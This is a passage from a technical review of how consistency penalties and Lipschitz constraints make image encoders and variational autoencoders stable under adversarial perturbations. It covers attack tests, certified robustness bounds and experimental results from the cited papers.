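# Consistency penalties and Lipschitz constraints for encoders that stay stable under adversarial input changes

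## Encoders, adversarial changes and two ways to limit their effect

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image, into a shorter list of numbers called a representation, or latent. A decoder reconstructs an input from its representation. Together they form an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its inputs. Engineers also train encoders without a decoder on very large collections of images, and publish them so that other people can attach a classifier or a search tool. These tools receive only the representation.

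An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker picks to alter a model's output as much as possible or bring it close to some target. For an encoder f and an input x, the attacker may use any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the attack radius ε is measured in a stated norm. The encoder is unstable at x if some such δ puts f(x + δ) far from f(x). A classifier c on top of the encoder receives only f(x + δ), so if this equals the representation of another image, no choice of c can tell the perturbed input from that image.

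So every system that uses the encoder has the same fault. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes how an attacker who has only a public encoder can craft perturbations that mislead classifiers the attacker has never seen, even after their owners have fine-tuned the model on local data. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes an earlier scenario in which a sender and a receiver save bandwidth by sharing an autoencoder and transmitting only representations. The attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page, the sender transmits its representation, and the receiver's decoder produces a request to pay money into the attacker's account.

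The two broad remedies are consistency penalties and Lipschitz constraints. A consistency penalty is an extra training term that grows with the distance between the representations of an input and an altered version of it. It acts only at the inputs used in training. A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the encoder's output can change as its input changes, and this limit holds for every input if the network satisfies the constraint.

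### The variational autoencoder

Much of the early evidence concerns the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over representations instead of a single one. For each input x it gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), one pair of numbers per dimension. The decoder g receives a random sample z = μ(x) + σ(x)·n, where n is standard normal noise. Training maximises

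E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z | x) is the encoder's Gaussian and the average runs over samples z from it.

The left-hand term measures reconstruction. It is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original input, and if the model treats pixels as Gaussian it amounts to the negative squared error between x and g(z), up to constants. The other term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when they coincide. Here it compares the encoder's Gaussian with a fixed prior p(z), almost always a standard normal distribution, and then it has a closed form:

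KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

It rises as the means move away from 0 or the standard deviations away from 1. *Amortized Variational Inference* (Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai, 2022) derives the whole expression as a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability of the data under the model. The difference between log p(x) and this bound is the divergence between q(z | x) and the true distribution of z given x.

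Neither term of the VAE objective compares q(z | x) with q(z | x + δ). The objective adds up a separate score for each training input, so a VAE can score well even if it encodes neighbouring images far apart. Ganguly and colleagues list inconsistent representations among the known problems of VAEs.

The sampling noise gives some protection, because the decoder has to reconstruct x from the whole cloud of samples around μ(x) and so learns to tolerate movements smaller than σ(x). But the encoder can shrink the cloud. By the formula above, halving σⱼ adds at most log 2, about 0.69, to the KL term for that dimension, and a sharper reconstruction may well lower the loss by more than that. Camuto and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020), likewise found that larger encoder variances and smaller encoder derivatives improve robustness.

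### The first attacks, and three tests

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) gave the first demonstration in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. They used MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 grey-scale handwritten digits, and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. For 25 pairs of original and target images, they looked for a perturbation δ that would make the autoencoder turn the original into the target. Targeting the output directly only blurred the reconstruction, so they targeted the representation instead. They minimised the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussians for the perturbed original and the target, plus a constant times ‖δ‖, and repeated this for 100 values of the constant.

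The attack worked, but it was much harder than attacking a classifier. Perturbations large enough to fool a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and each further step towards the target required a proportional increase in ‖δ‖. Tabacof and colleagues found the same proportionality in the raw scores of a classifier's last layer, but converting those scores into probabilities makes a gradual change abrupt. A classifier on top of an encoder should therefore fail earlier than a decoder does, and Kos and colleagues observed this a few months later. They trained a classifier on the representations of a VAE-GAN, a VAE with an additional network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. On MNIST the classifier reached 98.05% accuracy. Under a targeted attack its accuracy fell to 0% and it always predicted the attacker's chosen digit, yet many of the reconstructions did not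 turn into that digit.

Later work mostly uses three tests, all with a fixed radius.

**Latent-space attack.** The attacker picks a target input xₜ and moves the representation of x towards that of xₜ:

minimise KL(q(z | x + δ) ‖ q(z | xₜ)) over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues use this form in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2022). They replaced the adjustable constant of the 2016 attack with a hard limit so that comparisons between models would be consistent. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2022) uses a version without a target, which maximises the distance between f(x) and f(x + δ) within the radius. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calls the version with a target supervised and the one without a target unsupervised. The hard limit matters more in the unsupervised version.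 When Kos and colleagues tried that version without a limit, the search usually failed to give a reasonable example because the distance could always grow further.

**Maximum-damage attack.** The attacker makes the reconstruction differ as much as possible from the original reconstruction:

maximise ‖g(z′) − g(z)‖₂ over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

with z′ a sample from q(z | x + δ) and z a sample from q(z | x). Barrett and colleagues credit it to the 2020 work of Camuto and colleagues. Since the attack runs through the decoder, a good result can come from a smooth decoder as well as from a stable encoder.

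**PGD against a classifier on a frozen encoder.** The tester fixes the encoder's weights, trains a classifier c on its representations, and attacks the two together:

maximise loss(c(f(x + δ)), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in many small steps. Each step moves δ in the direction that raises the loss, according to the gradient, and then returns δ to the allowed radius if it has left it. The usual score is adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right. Definitions vary a little: *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) counts the inputs whose predicted class stays the same, right or wrong, which gives a higher figure whenever the classifier makes consistent mistakes.

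The choice of test can change the ranking of models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (2018), Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle attacked several autoencoders on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, using 20 image pairs from each. They scored resistance from 0 to 100. A plain VAE averaged 25 when the attack targeted the representation and 27 when it targeted the output. Their most resistant model, a version of the recurrent autoencoder DRAW that generates an image in 16 steps, scored 95 and 47. With only the attack on the representation, DRAW would have seemed nearly immune. Kos and colleagues found the opposite pattern on SVHN, where they turned about 85 of 100 images into convincing zeros by attacking the representation but only about 5 by attacking the output.

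### Consistency penalties

In general form, training with a consistency penalty minimises

task loss + λ · E[D(f(x), f(x′))],

where x′ is an altered version of x, D is a distance between representations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On its own the penalty has a useless optimum: an encoder that gives every input the same representation scores zero. Something in the task loss, a reconstruction term or a classification term, has to keep different inputs apart. The formula leaves two things open, and methods that share the name differ widely in both.

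One is how to pick x′. Random noise is the cheapest way, since it needs a single extra pass through the encoder per example. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add Gaussian noise to each training image and penalise only the excess over a permitted rate L:

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² − L²‖x − x′‖²).

They call this Lipschitz training, but it is a penalty on sampled neighbours, and they acknowledge that the network's true constant will in practice be higher than L. A semantic transformation, such as a small rotation or a crop, changes an image but keeps its content. Such changes can be very large measured pixel by pixel, so stability under rotation need not imply stability under small perturbations, or the reverse. Finding a worst-case x′ requires running an attack inside the training loop to search for the neighbour within the radius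 whose representation is furthest away. This method matches the threat most closely but takes the most computation, because each training example needs several forward and backward passes.

The other open choice is D. The simplest option is squared distance between representations. A VAE encoder outputs distributions, so KL divergence and Wasserstein distance are natural candidates, but they can give very different values. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ², whereas the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is just the squared difference. If the means differ by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.5 for σ = 0.1 and 50 for σ = 0.01, while the squared Wasserstein distance is 0.01 in both cases. An encoder can therefore lower a KL penalty by widening its Gaussians without moving their means closer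 together.

Cosine distance leaves a different gap, because it depends only on the angle between two representations and is zero when they point the same way, even if their lengths differ. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026), on identifying how radio signals carry their data, penalises the cosine distance between a clean and an adversarial representation, holding the clean one fixed during the update. The paper presents this as implicitly minimising the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, but that can hold at best for the representation's direction.

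### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. Equivalently, it is the smallest L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖ for every u and v.

If L is known, no perturbation within the radius ε can move the representation by more than Lε, whichever attack produced it. This requires ε to be measured in the same input norm as L. For example, if each pixel of a 784-pixel image can change by up to 0.1, the whole perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so the bound for a Euclidean L is 2.8L.

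A global Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from any real image. The local version keeps x fixed and takes the largest ratio ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ over perturbations δ within the radius. (Some definitions let both points vary within a region around x, which gives an equal or larger value.) The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), shows how much the global and local constants can differ. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that its global constant is exactly ¼, correcting earlier work that put it at 1. The slope reaches ¼ only at t = 0, and at t = 5 it is below 0.007.

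### The Jacobian, and what an average can miss

For small perturbations both remedies come down to the same object. To first order,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Jδ,

where J is the Jacobian of the encoder at x, the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches different directions. The longest possible Jδ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε is ε times the largest singular value, so a worst-case consistency penalty with squared distance acts on that value, which is also the local Lipschitz constant for a very small radius. Random noise does something else. If x′ = x + n, with n Gaussian of standard deviation s in each pixel, the average of ‖Jn‖² is s² times the sum of the squares of all entries of J. This sum, the squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖F², equals the sum of the squares of all the singular values.

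Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, were early in penalising that sum directly. Their contractive autoencoder minimises

reconstruction error + λ‖J‖F²

over the training set. The reconstruction error prevents the collapse to a constant. Another escape would be to shrink everything in the encoder and enlarge it again in the decoder, and they blocked it by making the two networks share their weights. With a single layer of sigmoid units the penalty costs about as much to compute as the reconstruction error does.

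They wanted good features for classification, and measured test error rather than resistance to attack. On MNIST, a network that started from contractive features had a test error of 1.14%, against 1.78% for one that started from a plain autoencoder, and the average norm of J was 24 times smaller. About 86% of the contractive encoder's units were in the flat ends of the sigmoid, against 50% for the plain one. This flatness may not extend far from the data points. In the technical report *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) measured how much the encoder shrank distances at increasing radii around held-out images. For the contractive autoencoder, the shrinking at first grew weaker with distance, up to roughly the largest distance between two training images. A small J at the data points describes the encoder's response only to very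 small δ, and an attack radius may well lie beyond the range where the expansion is accurate.

This differs from a denoising autoencoder, which receives a noisy input and has to reproduce the clean one. Rifai and colleagues show that, for small Gaussian noise and squared error, denoising approximately adds a penalty on the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction g(f(x)). The decoder can provide part of the reconstruction's stability, so the representation may remain more sensitive than the reconstruction. If only the encoder will be kept, a penalty on its own Jacobian is the better fit.

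The shrinking is also uneven. The encoder must keep the images in the data apart to reconstruct them, so some singular values stay large while the others fall. An average over directions hides this difference.

For example, suppose a linear encoder multiplies one of 784 pixels by 3 and each of the other 783 by 0.5. For simplicity, its representation has as many dimensions as the input. The multipliers are the singular values, so ‖J‖F² = 9 + 783 × 0.25 = 204.75. A perturbation of length 1 in a random direction moves the representation by a root mean square distance of √(204.75/784), or about 0.51. The worst perturbation of the same length changes only the pixel multiplied by 3 and moves the representation by 3.

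If that pixel had a multiplier of 0.5 like the rest, the movement under random noise would be 0.50 instead of 0.51, so a test with random noise could barely distinguish the two encoders, although one is six times as vulnerable. More samples hardly help, because a random direction needs more than eight times the typical component on the sensitive pixel to move the representation by even 1, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵ has that. A gradient finds the sensitive direction almost at once. Replacing a typical random direction of length 1 with the gradient direction of the squared movement raises the movement to about 2.4, and repeating the step raises it to 3.00 to two decimals.

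Kos and colleagues ran the corresponding control on real autoencoders and found that random noise of the same magnitude as their adversarial perturbations did not significantly change the MNIST reconstructions.

Training on noise does put some pressure on the sensitive pixel's multiplier. In the linear example, the penalty's gradient with respect to the multiplier of 3 is six times its gradient with respect to a multiplier of 0.5, so training would shrink the large one fastest if nothing opposed it. But reconstruction may oppose it, and the sensitive pixel contributes only 9 of the penalty's 204.75 units. An encoder can therefore reach a low average and still be highly sensitive in one direction. Detecting that direction requires computing the largest singular value or running an attack that searches for it.

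## What can be proved from Lipschitz constants

The largest singular value of the Jacobian at an input measures how much a very small perturbation of that input can change the encoder's output. Certified robustness is a proved limit on the change from any perturbation up to a given size, so it needs a bound that holds across the whole attack radius. For a deep network, the standard way to get one is to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant and multiply the bounds.

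### Multiplying the constants of layers

Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L₁, and that a function h, which receives the output of f, has constant L₂. Then

‖h(f(u)) − h(f(v))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L₂L₁ ‖u − v‖,

so the combined function has a constant of at most L₂L₁. The same step works for any number of layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. Luo and colleagues prove two further rules. Constants add when functions add, so a residual block, which outputs x + h(x), has a constant of at most 1 plus that of h. When a network outputs two vectors side by side, as a VAE encoder does with μ(x) and σ(x), the square of its constant is at most the sum of the two squared constants.

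The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually well above the network's true constant. The two are equal only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 3. Each layer has constant 3, so the product is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by 1.5, which is the true constant. The overestimate compounds with depth, so a factor of 1.5 per layer becomes a factor of about 58 over ten layers.

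Computing the exact constant would remove the slack, but Khan and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for all networks. Searching for inputs where the encoder's output changes fastest is much easier, but it gives only a lower bound on the constant, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

In a few simple cases, the robustness radius can be computed exactly. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, study a linear encoder z = Wx followed by a linear two-class classifier, whose score is u·z plus a constant. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change this score by at most ε‖Wᵀu‖, and one perturbation reaches this bound. If the score is m away from the decision threshold, the largest radius within which the prediction is guaranteed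 not to change is therefore m/‖Wᵀu‖. For non-linear classifiers, they too have to multiply Lipschitz constants instead.

### Building layers with a known constant

Barrett and colleagues choose the constant before training and build layers that cannot exceed it, with a method that Anil, Lucas and Grosse published in 2019. It starts from matrices whose rows or columns are orthonormal, because all their singular values equal 1. Björck orthonormalisation moves a weight matrix W towards the nearest such matrix by repeating an update. In the simplest version, which Barrett and colleagues use, the update is

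W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each update changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Repeated updates take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. If the starting value is between 0 and √3, the result never exceeds 1, so after stopping early the layer can shrink its inputs more than intended, but the Lipschitz bound still holds. Barrett and colleagues repeat the update 3 times per pass at first and 50 times per pass in a final stage of fine-tuning. The update uses only matrix products, so gradients pass through it and the layer can be trained as usual.

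ReLU would also keep the bound valid, but it uses less slope than the bound permits because its slope is zero for negative inputs. If no later layer can stretch anything, the network cannot recover the lost slope. GroupSort avoids this by dividing a layer's outputs into small groups and sorting each group in ascending order, which rearranges the numbers without shrinking any of them.

The function |x| shows the difference between sorting and ReLU. An orthonormal layer can turn x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting the pair gives (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2), and a last layer with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2 returns |x|, with the full slope of 1. If ReLU replaces the sorting, one entry becomes 0 and the other becomes |x|/√2, and a last layer with two weights of 1/√2 returns only |x|/2.

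A network built from such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying the output of each of its K linear layers by M^(1/K) changes this bound to M. Barrett and colleagues use three layers, so the factor for M = 5 is 1.71 per layer.

### Stability of a random reconstruction

For a classifier, a certificate can rule out any change in the predicted class. A VAE's reconstruction is continuous and random. Almost any perturbation changes it a little, and two samples from the same clean input already differ. Camuto and colleagues therefore proposed a probabilistic criterion in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*. In the general form that Barrett and colleagues later named, a model is (r, p)-robust to a perturbation δ if

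P(‖g(z′) − g(z)‖₂ ≤ r) > p,

where z′ and z are samples for the perturbed and the clean input. In words, with probability above p, the reconstruction moves by at most r. (Barrett and colleagues write ε for p.) Camuto and colleagues set p to ½ and measure the movement from g(μ(x)), the reconstruction without sampling noise. The robustness margin at x is the largest R such that the model meets the criterion for every perturbation shorter than R.

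Their main theorem gives a lower bound on this margin:

R ≥ minⱼ σⱼ(x) · Φ⁻¹(P₀) / ‖J‖F, up to higher-order terms.

Here P₀ is the probability that sampling noise alone keeps the reconstruction within r, J is the Jacobian of the encoder mean, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The proof assumes the worst-case decoder, for which a flat boundary divides the latent space into acceptable and unacceptable reconstructions. If samples land on the acceptable side with probability 0.9, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, and moving the mean that far toward the boundary lowers the probability to ½. If the smallest σⱼ is 0.1, this distance is 0.128 in the latent space. To first order, when ‖J‖F = 2, a perturbation must have length at least 0.064 to move the mean that far.

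The Frobenius norm makes the bound conservative. For the linear encoder with one sensitive pixel, the norm is 14.3 and the largest singular value is 3, so using the singular value would certify a radius almost five times as large.

Other simplifications could make the bound too optimistic. It rests on a linear approximation, which is exact for a ReLU network only while the perturbation stays within one linear piece. It also assumes that the perturbation affects only the encoder's mean. Camuto and colleagues support this assumption with attacks on 25 images per model, in which most of the damage came through the mean. J and P₀ are available only after training and for one input at a time, and P₀ is usually estimated from samples, so the bound is a weaker kind of certificate than one that covers every input in advance. It is still a good diagnostic, since it rose almost linearly with numerical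 estimates of the margin on 5 networks and 25 inputs.

### A margin chosen before training

Barrett and colleagues prove a bound of that second kind, assuming that the decoder g is a-Lipschitz, the encoder mean μ is b-Lipschitz and the encoder standard deviation σ is c-Lipschitz. Their proof has four steps.

1. Since g is a-Lipschitz, the reconstruction moves by at most r whenever ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ r/a. It is enough to bound the movement of the representation.
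2. The two samples are independent Gaussians, so z′ − z is Gaussian too. Its mean is μ(x + δ) − μ(x), which has length at most b‖δ‖, and its variances are σ²(x + δ) + σ²(x).
3. The average of ‖z′ − z‖² is the squared length of that mean plus the sum of the variances. It is at most b²‖δ‖² + (c‖δ‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)².
4. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. The chance that ‖z′ − z‖² exceeds (r/a)² is therefore at most the bound in step 3 divided by (r/a)².

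The criterion holds as long as this chance stays below 1 − p. If the designer fixes σ for all inputs, c drops out, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives a margin that holds for every input:

R ≥ √((1 − p)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

Every quantity on the right side of the bound is a design choice. With r = 8, p = 0.5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and a = b = 5, the expression under the root is 0.5 × 2.56 − 0.04 = 1.24, so the certified margin is √1.24/5, or about 0.22. Raising a and b to 10 reduces the margin to √0.28/10, or about 0.05. If the standard deviation can vary with the input and also has a Lipschitz constant of 5, the margin for a = b = 5 falls to about 0.14 at an input where ‖σ(x)‖ = 0.1.

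These guarantees are weak. On a 28 × 28 image, a perturbation of length 0.22 amounts to about two of 255 grey levels at every pixel, while the allowed movement of 8 amounts to 0.29 of the full brightness range at every pixel. Setting p = 0.5 only means that a reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within this distance. At p = 0.99 the expression under the root is negative, so the formula certifies nothing. For such cases, Barrett and colleagues have a second bound that uses a tail bound for the chi-squared distribution instead of Markov's inequality. With their 10 latent dimensions and a = b = 5, it still certifies perturbations of length up to about 0.13 at p = 0.99.

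Some of the weakness is avoidable. Step 3 effectively counts the variance as 4‖σ‖² instead of the exact 2‖σ‖², but correcting this raises the first margin only from 0.223 to 0.224. The Lipschitz constant of the decoder's final sigmoid matters far more. Barrett and colleagues take it to be 1, but the correct value is ¼. A decoder built by their method for a = 5 is therefore 1.25-Lipschitz, and the same formula certifies a margin of about 0.90, four times as large, with no change to the weights.

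Barrett and colleagues checked the theory by training fully connected Lipschitz-VAEs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing. To estimate each margin, they ran maximum-damage attacks from several random starting points, beginning with a large radius and lowering it until no attack broke the criterion. All the estimated margins were larger than the proved ones, often much larger. This is expected if the theorem is correct, so the check mainly tests the implementation. The gap could come from a loose bound or from attacks that missed the worst perturbation, and the results are not enough to determine which.

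On the same MNIST images, the Lipschitz-VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than standard VAEs at every constant tried, and smaller constants gave larger margins. Barrett and colleagues found constants between about 5 and 10 most useful, because reconstructions were too poor at lower values and the models were only about as robust as a standard VAE at higher ones.

### Whether latent noise helps

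The two theorems seem to conflict on the effect of noise. A larger σ increases the margin in Camuto and colleagues' bound, as long as P₀ stays high, but only reduces it in Barrett and colleagues' bound. At a = b = 12 and ‖σ‖ = 0.25, one of the settings in Barrett and colleagues' experiments, the noise leaves no margin.

The difference comes from what each proof assumes about the decoder. Barrett and colleagues bound its Lipschitz constant, so noise only makes the output move more. Camuto and colleagues use only a measure of how well the decoder tolerates noise, and the more noise it tolerates, the further an attacker has to push the encoder's mean.

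Noise during training also changes the decoder. Camuto and Willetts (2022), in *Variational Autoencoders*, analyse this by splitting the decoder into low- and high-frequency components. The expected squared reconstruction error equals the squared error of the average reconstruction plus the variance of the reconstructions. A steep decoder turns wide latent noise into a large variance, so training with a larger noise scale σ favours flatter decoders. In a toy problem, they trained a VAE to reproduce the function sinc(5t) from a single latent number. As they raised the fixed encoder noise from 0.1 to 1.0, the reconstructed curve lost its fast oscillations.

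Camuto and Willetts call the effect a soft Lipschitz constraint. Their inequality limits the variance of a decoder output to *L*² times the squared size of the noise, where *L* is the decoder's Lipschitz constant. A small *L* therefore guarantees a small variance, but a small variance doesn't guarantee a small *L*, because a decoder can be nearly flat where the samples usually fall and very steep elsewhere. Training with noise may well lower the decoder's constant, but it doesn't give a number that could replace *a*.

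### The scale of the latent space

Lowering an encoder's Lipschitz constant does not by itself limit the damage an attacker can do. If the encoder divides every representation by 10 and the decoder multiplies its input by 10 before doing anything else, the encoder's Lipschitz constant falls to a tenth of its original value. The reconstructions don't change, and an attacker can do exactly as much damage as before.

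An encoder's Lipschitz constant means little on its own. It limits how far a perturbation can move a representation, and that limit has to be compared with the distances between the representations of different inputs. Suppose one encoder has constant 1 and places two classes 10 apart, and another has constant 0.1 and places them 0.5 apart. With a decision boundary halfway between the classes, the first certifies a radius of 5/1 = 5 and the second a radius of 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, so the second gives a weaker guarantee despite its smaller constant.

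In a VAE, the latent noise can serve as the unit of length. Stretching the latent space by a factor of 10 turns the encoder's Lipschitz constant a into 10a, the decoder's constant b into b/10 and the noise scale σ into 10σ. The margin of Barrett and colleagues stays the same because its formula includes all three. The product ab does not change either. An autoencoder that reproduces two different images perfectly must have ab ≥ 1, because otherwise the reconstructions would be closer together than the images are. Training therefore cannot keep lowering a without raising b or making the reconstructions less accurate.

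The VAE's KL term only weakly fixes the scale. Shrinking σ tenfold adds at most log 10, about 2.3, to the KL term for each dimension, and shrinking the means lowers it. In Barrett and colleagues' plots of two-dimensional MNIST representations, the Lipschitz-VAEs instead increased the scale, spreading representations far beyond the prior, while a standard VAE kept them close to it. They tentatively suggest that a decoder with a limited slope needs representations further apart to produce different images. A larger weight on the KL term reduced the spread, as this explanation would predict.

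The same caution applies to arguments that a structural change improves certificates by reducing norms. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparse projections lower ‖Wᵀu‖ and so enlarge the certified radius m/‖Wᵀu‖. But the radius grows only if m does not shrink by the same proportion or more.

This flaw does more damage in consistency penalties, because minimizing the penalty favors smaller representations. Dividing all representations by 10 divides a penalty on squared distance by 100. If a decoder or a classifier's last layer can undo the change, the task loss stays the same, so gradient descent can greatly reduce the penalty without making the encoder more stable. A task loss that keeps inputs apart prevents total collapse but may not prevent partial collapse. If the training labels only distinguish cats from dogs, an encoder can give every dog almost the same representation without raising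 the task loss, which makes it hard to tell breeds apart later.

Scaling down all of an encoder's representations reduces how far they move when the input changes. To correct for this, one can divide the movement by the typical distance between representations of different inputs. One can also measure the movement in units of latent noise, as a KL penalty does, although wider Gaussians still lower the penalty.

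### Built-in limits and sampled penalties

The prototype classifiers of Khan and colleagues have a theorem that deals correctly with scale, but a training method that does not meet its assumptions. A prototype classifier stores one or more example points per class and assigns each input to the class of the nearest one. Let d⁺ be the distance from f(x) to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving f(x) by less than (d⁻ − d⁺)/2 cannot change the decision, because each distance changes by at most the length of the movement. This quantity is the margin. If the encoder stretches distances from x by at most L, it follows that no perturbation of x shorter than

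margin / L

can change the decision. The margin is in the units of the latent space, so it shrinks along with L if the encoder merely scales everything down.

The theorem requires the limit L to hold for every perturbation within the radius, but the training penalty acts only on randomly sampled neighbours. Khan and colleagues set L to 0.032 and found that, after training, 25% of sampled pairs still exceeded the limit on MNIST, as did 95% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

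Even zero violations would prove little, because random directions are rarely the worst ones. The MNIST encoder has 784 inputs and only 16 outputs, so its Jacobian J has at most 16 non-zero singular values. Khan and colleagues measured an average stretch of 0.028 in random directions, which is below the limit of 0.032. If the encoder is roughly linear over the range of the noise, this average implies that the Frobenius norm ‖J‖F is at least 0.028 × √784, or 0.78. The largest singular value is then at least 0.78/√16, or about 0.2, and it is higher if the 16 values are unequal. So an attacker can probably find a direction with at least six times the permitted stretch.

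The margin is certified for movements in the latent space, but there is no certified radius for perturbations of the image, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Their gains are in empirical robustness. On MNIST, their combined model kept about 53% accuracy under PGD when each pixel could change by up to 0.2, while every model without the penalty dropped to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distortion needed to change a prototype classifier's decision, measured with another attack, was 0.194 both with and without the penalty.

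A stronger penalty does not guarantee that the constraint holds either. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 reduced the share of pairs in violation on MNIST from 87% to 4% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the same change left 40% of pairs in violation and lowered accuracy from 78% to 67%. Training losses also looked nearly the same for L = 0.032 as for L = 0, which only a constant encoder can satisfy. At this setting, the method seems to work as an ordinary consistency penalty, which pulls the encodings of neighbouring inputs together as far as the classification loss allows.

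Orthonormal layers keep the network within the Lipschitz limit before training starts and after every training step. The limit holds in all directions and at all inputs, so there are no violations for sampling to miss. However, the network can learn only functions within the limit.

### Certified networks in 2026

Most current work on built-in limits concerns classifiers. For a network that outputs one score per class and has constant L, the certified radius at a correctly classified input is

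(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (√2 L).

The √2 appears because moving the list of scores by a distance t changes the difference between any two of them by at most √2·t. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing all scores by a constant divides the numerator and L by the same factor, so the radius stays the same, which is the scale argument again. But L does matter during training, because the standard loss converts score differences into probabilities on a fixed scale. A network with a small L therefore cannot become confident even where it should.

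Chiron and colleagues use this to choose L automatically. After each pass through the training data, they check whether the network is over- or underconfident on held-out images and lower or raise L accordingly. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The loss also has a separate offset parameter, which pushes the network towards larger score differences and shifts the balance towards robustness.

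Their CIFAR-10 results compare certified and empirical robustness. The certified column gives the share of test images with a proved Euclidean radius of at least 36/255, about 0.14. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at the larger radius of 0.5.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 0.14 (%) | Under AutoAttack at 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
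| Ordinary | 93.0 | none | 0.3 |
| On PGD examples | 87.0 | none | 61.9 |
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 53.0 |

The best certified model has a proof for 63% of the test images but loses 16 points of clean accuracy. Training on PGD examples does better on both of the other measures but provides no proofs. In the row for L = 128, hardly any test image has a proved radius of 0.14, yet AutoAttack fails on a third of the test images at more than three times that radius, which suggests that the certificates can be very loose. The proofs cover a much smaller share of images on harder data. With L chosen automatically and no offset, the certified share at 0.14 was 10% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 13% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200.

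Researchers have certified Lipschitz networks for classification and for segmentation, which labels every pixel, but according to *LipSSD* (2026) not yet for object detection, which locates and labels the objects in a picture. The paper presents an object detector with Lipschitz-constrained layers. Training takes about twice as long as for the standard version, but the finished detector needs no extra computation to run, because the constrained weights go into ordinary layers. It is competitive on two of three datasets but does worse than the standard detector on clean images from the third, Pascal VOC. The paper suggests that matching the standard detector on Pascal VOC may require encoders with Lipschitz constant 1 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

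## Experiments with consistency penalties in small autoencoders

Consistency penalties come without proofs, so the evidence for them is experimental. The best-controlled experiments use VAEs small enough for one team to train the same network with and without a penalty, then attack both versions in the same way. Much of this work follows from a diagnosis by Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (2020).

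### What the VAE objective leaves open

Averaged over a training set, the VAE objective equals, up to a constant,

−KL(π(x) q(z | x) ‖ p(x | z) p(z)).

Here π is the distribution that is uniform over the training images and zero elsewhere. The objective always multiplies the encoder's output q(z | x) by π(x), so the output for an image outside the training set has no effect on the objective.

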